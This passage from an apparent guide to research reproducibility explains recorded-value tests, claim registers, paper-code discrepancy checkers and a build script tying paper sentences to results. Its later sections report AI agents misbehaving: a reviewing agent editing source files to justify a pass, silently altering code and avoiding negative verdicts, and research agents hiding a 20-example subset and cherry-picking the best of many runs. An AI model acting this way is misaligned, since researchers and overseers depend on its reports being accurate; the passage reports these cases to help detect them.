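Recorded values are the right choice when a change is meant to leave the results alone, which programmers call refactoring. Suppose a researcher rewrites a slow attribution loop to process many inputs at once. Before starting, the researcher saves the old program's scores on a varied set of inputs, then checks that the new program returns the same scores, apart from small rounding differences. For F with 10 steps, the right expected answer in this test is (9.24, 4.62), including the old program's errors. If the scores changed to (8, 4), the researcher would want to know, because the rewrite would have done more than intended. Repairing the errors in a separate change makes mistakes easier to find.

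SHAP's release 0.52.0 may be an example. The developers rewrote the layer that connects the library's Python code to its compiled code, and the same release added tests described as "SHAP values baselines". If those tests store earlier outputs, as the name suggests, they are suited to checking that the rewrite left the outputs unchanged, but less suited to checking whether the outputs were right. For the two decision trees from earlier, such a test would record the uneven scores of (32.5, 17.5) as the expected output.

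Recording is also useful when no reference value exists, as with a large language model. A researcher can save the model's attribution scores on 50 prompts and compare them with new scores after upgrading PyTorch or changing the graphics processor. A difference doesn't show which version is right, so the researcher needs to find out before combining results from both.

Calling a test's saved file "recorded scores" instead of "expected scores" makes it harder to mistake for a specification. The file should also name the version of the code that produced it. Many testing tools can replace all the saved values with one command. If people run it whenever a test fails, the test will accept every change, so somebody should explain each difference before saving the new values.

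## Keeping written claims consistent with the checks

The checks described so far cover code, methods and models, but not the paper that reports them. A researcher can run sound checks and then write a sentence that claims more than they support, or change the code and forget to update the sentence.

### How often text and evidence disagree

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that review interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. It uses a yes-or-no checklist to assess coherence (whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree), reproducibility (whether the code runs and gives the reported results) and generalisability (whether the finding holds on a new model or example). The researchers tried it on 30 research outputs. An AI agent produced 20 of these, ten replicating published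 work and ten investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten.

Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These rates make the research look worse than it was, because an item counted as failed if any of three evaluation runs failed it. The reproducibility items also cover duplicated code and code blocks that crash, and the research agents often fixed a crash in a later block. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests, which affected all 20 agent outputs and four of the ten human outputs.

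One of the more worrying individual failures occurred in a replication about predicting acronyms. The research agent evaluated its circuit with a correlation between logits (a model's raw output scores) and reported 0.66. Its code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got 0.72. The human reviewer didn't notice the problem. The correct figure was better than the reported one, so the agent wasn't hiding a bad result, but a reader would wrongly assume that 0.66 was for the whole dataset.

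In another replication, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One human-written repository had no code for two analyses that its paper reported.

Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of items, but agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Some of this drop was inevitable because several items concern whether the code runs. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, one per output, and they also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgements. The 51 extra problems are therefore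 plausible, but nobody independent of the project has confirmed them.

### Comparing a paper with its code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines a paper–code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method a paper describes and its code. The code may do something different, leave out a step, or include an important step that the paper doesn't mention. The definition excludes bugs, settings that users can change in a configuration file, and routine details such as adding a tiny number to a denominator.

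In one example, a paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned amounts. The code first passes both amounts through a sigmoid, which forces them between 0 and 1. If a researcher calculated reference values from the paper's formula, a correct attribution program would fail the test because the code computes a different function from the formula.

The SciCoQA dataset has 92 real discrepancies from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, and 543 that GPT-5 inserted into real code. The two best of 22 language models found 46.7% of the real ones. Steps missing from the paper were the hardest to find, because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention and the model has to identify the ones that matter. The 20 unreported examples in the acronym study are this kind of discrepancy.

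The models were much better at avoiding false alarms. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 reports that matched no discrepancy in the dataset. They judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports and 85.7% of GPT-5's to be correct. Together with the known cases, this brought the total for those papers to 129 discrepancies. Every paper in the dataset has at least one discrepancy, so this total doesn't show how common discrepancies are in papers generally.

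Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, attribute the low detection rate partly to searching in one direction. A model tends to take a statement from the paper and look for matching code, which can't reveal a step that appears only in the code. Their system, Dude, also starts from the code and looks for a matching description. These are the results on the 92 real discrepancies with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Share of discrepancies found | Share of reports that were correct |
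|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The plain two-way search raises false alarms when an agent assumes one implementation of a vague sentence and objects to any other, or when it reports trivial details of the setup. Dude makes its agents reread the paper's wording before deciding, and it ignores code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. The percentages of correct reports leave out valid discrepancies that weren't in the dataset. Even Dude missed 18 of the 92, so when such a tool finds no discrepancies, that doesn't establish that the paper and the code agree.

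### An earlier case from psychology

Psychologists automated a simpler check about a decade ago. In a result such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", the p-value can be calculated from the test statistic (2.0) and its degrees of freedom (28). A free program called statcheck finds such results in an article, recalculates the p-values and flags any that don't match, allowing for rounding. In this example, t = 2.0 gives p = .055, but the program accepts the result because 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives p = .0498.

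In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. About half of the articles with readable significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that changed whether a result was significant.

Checking before publication seems to help. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted statcheck and two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted it. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes at those journals may explain part of the difference.

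Statcheck reads only results in the exact style of the American Psychological Association. In a comparison with a manual search, it read 67.5% of the results. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that it skips a result if the comma before the p-value is replaced with a semicolon, and that it omits skipped results from its output. An author who sees no warnings therefore can't tell whether the results were correct or the program never read them. Any automatic check of a text should report how many claims it examined.

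Even a perfect version of statcheck would have missed the 0.66, because it tests only whether the numbers in a result agree with one another, and they could agree even if they all came from the wrong analysis.

### Real numbers from the wrong source

That kind of error may be common. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for the value in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

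Their own program also tests whether the words around a number identify the right source, and compares that match with the matches for similar numbers nearby. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims. Annotators could also trace most of the uncertified claims they sampled (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so an uncertified number may still be sound.

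The study covers AI agents on a single benchmark, and people may make different mistakes. But anyone can take a number from the wrong row of a long results table. Recording each number's source while writing takes a few seconds, and the source is difficult to recover later.

### A claim register

This belongs in the claim register introduced earlier. Some proposals for reviewing research use a similar table. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) lists each claim with its evidence, a caveat and a status such as "partial" or "unsupported". *FactReview* (2026) records the page and passage, the source of each piece of evidence, a status, and advice on how to use the result. Unlike a reviewer, an author can still change the sentence, so an author's register should also include the threshold and the wording the check permits.

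These four entries use examples from earlier sections, where F = x₁² · x₂ at the input (2, 3) with a zero baseline, and the attention head is the invented one from the claim about capitals:

| ID | Draft sentence | Check | Latest result | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The attributions sum exactly to the change in output. | Residual on F no larger than 0.05 | −0.03 | The attributions on F sum to the change in output to within 0.05. |
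| C2 | x₁ matters twice as much as x₂. | Ratio of the integrated gradients scores between 1.99 and 2.01 | 2.00 | At (2, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ twice the credit of x₂. |
| C3 | This head drives the answer. | 95% interval for the fall in the gap entirely above 1.0 | 1.2 to 1.5 | Replacing the head's output lowers the gap between the capitals' scores by at least 1.0 on average. |
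| C4 | The head has no effect on currencies. | 90% interval entirely between −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.4 to 1.0 | We could not establish whether the head affects currencies. |

In C1, the check passes but the sentence is false, because a residual of −0.03 isn't an exact match. The author can change "exactly" to "to within 0.05" or improve the calculation. With Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the author could tighten the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ in double precision and write "to within rounding error".

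The draft of C2 leaves out the method, so a reader who correctly used Shapley values or removal would get equal scores and conclude that the sentence was wrong.

C4 is the only entry whose check fails, and its permitted wording reflects that. The register is meant to make the text agree with the evidence, so a failed check can stay in it permanently. A known discrepancy can go in the same file, next to its strict expected failure.

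Each entry also needs the exact source of its result, including the model, the dataset, the number of examples and the field in the results file. An entry for the acronym circuit with "examples: 20" beside "dataset: all" would have exposed the problem before anyone reran the code.

### Generating the numbers

Authors can avoid copying errors by writing a placeholder such as `{C3.low}` in the draft and having a program fill in the value from the results file. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes documents that also compute fragments of text from the data, including comparisons such as whether one system is faster than another. Readers can trace each fragment back to its data.

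Generated numbers can still be wrong, because an author can insert the wrong field. Descriptive field names make this mistake less likely, since `accuracy.capitals.heldout` and `accuracy.currencies.heldout` are harder to confuse than `acc2` and `acc3`. The words around a number also stay the same when the number changes, so "a large fall of 1.35" could become "a large fall of 0.35".

*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, uses a looser link. As the system writes a paper, it tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log. A program then checks that the number in the sentence is within 5% of the number in the log. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the failures came from the program misreading the text, for example by treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. The numbers that passed match the lines the system chose,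 but the program doesn't check whether those were the right lines. The tolerance is also too wide for copied numbers, which should differ only by rounding, since it would accept 12.5 in place of 12.

### A build that fails when the evidence changes

This short program can run at the start of the build, the automatic process that turns the draft into the finished paper. Each claim in the draft ends with a marker such as `[C3]`, which a later step removes.

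```python
import hashlib, json, re, sys
from pathlib import Path

register = json.loads(Path("claims.json").read_text())
results = json.loads(Path("results.json").read_text())
text = Path("paper.md").read_text()

cited = set(re.findall(r"\[(C\d+)\]", text))
problems = [f"{c}: cited, not registered" for c in cited - set(register)]
problems += [f"{c}: registered, not cited" for c in set(register) - cited]

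for c in cited & set(register):
    entry = register[c]
    check = Path(entry["check_file"]).read_bytes()
    now = {"result": results.get(c),
           "threshold": entry["threshold"],
           "check": hashlib.sha256(check).hexdigest()}
    if now != entry["approved"]:
        problems.append(f"{c}: result, threshold or check has changed")
    if entry["wording"] not in text:
        problems.append(f"{c}: wording differs from the register")

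if problems:
    sys.exit("\n".join(problems))
```

The `approved` field holds the result, the threshold and a hash of the check's code from the last time someone compared the sentence with the evidence. If any of these changes, the build stops, even if the check still passes, and someone has to reread the sentence before approving the new values. The results file should store numbers rounded as they appear in the paper, or harmless variation between runs will stop the build every time.

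The program hashes only the file that contains the check, so it would miss a change in a shared function that the check calls. People can also approve new values without reading the sentence, just as they can update recorded test results without looking at them.

### Claims without checks, and checks without claims

The build checks only the sentences that an author has marked. A second program can list every unmarked sentence that contains a digit or a word such as "because", "causes", "drives", "only", "exactly" or "always". Many of these won't need a check, so a person has to go through the list. The abstract and figure captions are the best places to start, because many readers read little else.

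Checks that the paper doesn't mention also deserve attention. Suppose a researcher runs four null controls, one fails, and the paper describes only the other three. Every sentence could be true and every number could match its file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which AI agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Removing the selection that went beyond the task's rules left little of the claimed improvement. A list of completed runs that no claim cites would have shown what the agents left out.

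Keeping written claims consistent with the checks depends on knowing which versions of the model, data and code produced each result. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, saves the state of a project's files as a commit, which is identified by a hash. One commit should identify the model, data, code and text together. Model weights and datasets are often too large to store in Git, so the commit can instead contain a small file with their hashes.

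A results file can't name the commit that contains it, because adding the name would change the commit's hash. Authors can work around this by copying the final commit into an empty folder before publication, running every check again and comparing the new results with the paper. This also reveals missing files. Bai and colleagues found a published repository with a notebook that wouldn't open because of a syntax error, which would have stopped a clean run.

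### What to do when a check fails

Suppose the researcher reruns C3 on a new version of the model, and the interval is now 0.7 to 0.9. That is below the "at least 1.0" in the sentence, so the sentence can't stay as it is. The researcher can repair the code, narrow the claim or withdraw it.

Repairing the code is right if it has a fault, such as patching the wrong token, that someone can demonstrate without pointing to the disappointing result. Otherwise, the researcher can narrow the claim, for example by limiting it to the old version of the model or reporting the new interval. But if the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.5 to fit the new data, the weaker claim needs a test on fresh prompts. Withdrawing the claim also means removing everything that depends on it, such as advice to edit that head.

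Changing the check needs a stricter rule, for the same reason that thresholds have to be set before results are seen. The reason for the change must apply whatever the result had been. For example, if the code compares only the first token of each capital's name, San José and San Salvador may share that token, and the gap between them would then be zero whatever the head does. Leaving out such pairs is justified, because they would be just as useless if C3 had passed. "The threshold was too strict for this model" isn't a valid reason, because nobody would have said it after a pass.

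The researcher should log each change to a check with the date, the reason, the person responsible, and the results before and after, and retest every claim that uses the check, including those that passed earlier. People look harder for faults after an unwelcome result, so if they correct only the failed claims, the remaining errors will mostly favour the paper. A colleague who doesn't know the result can better judge whether the reason for the change is good enough.

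The agent could have corrected the text of the acronym study in two honest ways. It could have kept the 0.66 and stated that this figure came from the first 20 examples, or scored the whole dataset and reported 0.72. Scoring the whole dataset is better, since the agent gave no reason for choosing those 20.

### Matching verbs to evidence

A verb can claim more than the check tested, even when every number is right. These sentences return to the earlier example of a layer in a language model and its refusals of harmful requests:

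| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Activity in this layer is associated with refusal. | The activations differ between requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. |
| Activity in this layer predicts refusal. | A classifier fitted on some requests is accurate on new ones. |
| This change to the layer causes refusals. | Making the change increases refusals, and control edits of the same size don't. |
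| This layer is necessary for refusal. | Removing its contribution, by a stated method, stops refusals on the tested requests. |

Several common verbs make causal claims that are easy to miss. "Uses", "relies on", "drives" and "is responsible for" all imply that the output would change if the component did. Researchers often use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can read the information, but many readers will assume that the model uses it.

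According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associational quantities. These become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state. This is right for claims about the world. For example, if a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure, an attribution doesn't show what would happen if a doctor lowered the patient's blood pressure. But the warning is too broad for claims about the model. Replacing an input with a baseline value and rerunning the model is an intervention, so the result supports a claim such as "replacing this value with the baseline lowers the predicted risk by 0.1".

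Adding "may" to soften a strong verb doesn't narrow the claim. No result could refute "this head may drive the answer", but a test could refute "replacing the head's output lowers the gap by at least 1.0". "May" is appropriate for an explanation that nobody has tested yet, but once a test has been run, the text should say what it found.

### How a passing suite can mislead

A written claim can be misleading even when every check passes, because a check may test a weaker claim than the one written. In one output that Bai and colleagues examined, the validation code checked whether items were in a list, not whether they were valid for the task.

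One way to find such gaps is to imagine the worst result that would still pass and check whether the sentence would still be true. For C1, that result could be the scores (1000, −988) from earlier, which would make "the attributions are accurate" badly wrong. For C3, the head could lower the gap by barely more than 1.0 from its normal 4.0. Nearly three quarters of the gap would remain, so "drives the answer" would be an exaggeration. The permitted wording would still be true in both cases.

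If the check in the acronym study had required a correlation of at least 0.6, it would have passed with both the first 20 examples and the whole dataset. The test suite would not have revealed that the paper described the wrong sample.

Summaries often join several claims in one sentence, and such a sentence is supported only if every claim passes. For example, "The head selects capitals and leaves currencies alone" combines C3 with C4. Only C3 has passed, so the author should drop the second half or test it with more data.

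### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer that runs code can quickly find errors that reading alone would miss. In the MechEvalAgent study, human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on an agent's work and about an hour on a human-written repository.

The tool also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. When told to rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the copy without saying so. Bai and colleagues also noticed that it tended to avoid negative verdicts. They restricted its access to files and used version control to detect unauthorised changes. Both precautions are sensible for anyone using such a tool.

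The human reviewers found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual prompts, the research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, when it came from translation alone. The human reviewers also made mistakes. One reviewer criticised an agent for switching models without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only after the original model failed to load.

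Verdicts can also depend on which model reviews the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers written by AI agents, using a second judge with a different model and different software. The second judge ranked the agents' developers in the same order as the original judge but passed twice as many papers. "An AI reviewer found no problems" therefore means little unless the authors name the reviewer and say how often it detects known problems.

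A researcher can measure that rate by altering, say, ten sentences in a copy of the draft so that each contradicts its check, then counting how many the reviewer finds. This will probably overestimate how many real errors the reviewer would find. On SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted discrepancies but fewer than half of the real ones, partly because it had written the planted ones itself. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed discrepancies more serious than false alarms, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but may be falsely assured by a miss. Liu and colleagues likewise want people to make the final judgement, even with Dude's higher detection rate.

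The writer of a claim shouldn't be the only author of its test. Someone who thinks "exactly" means "to within 0.05" will write both the claim and the test with that misunderstanding, so the test can pass when the claim is false. An AI agent that writes both has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent behind the "strongly supports" claim may have remembered the conclusion of the published study it was replicating. To prevent this kind of copying in their own checks, they had a fresh session of the model rerun each experiment without access to the original report.

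A research team can do something similar by giving a colleague the sentence, the model and the data, but not the existing check or its result, and asking how they would test the claim. If the colleague proposes measuring something else, the sentence is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting before anyone runs another test. This takes too long for every claim, but it is practical for the few in the abstract.
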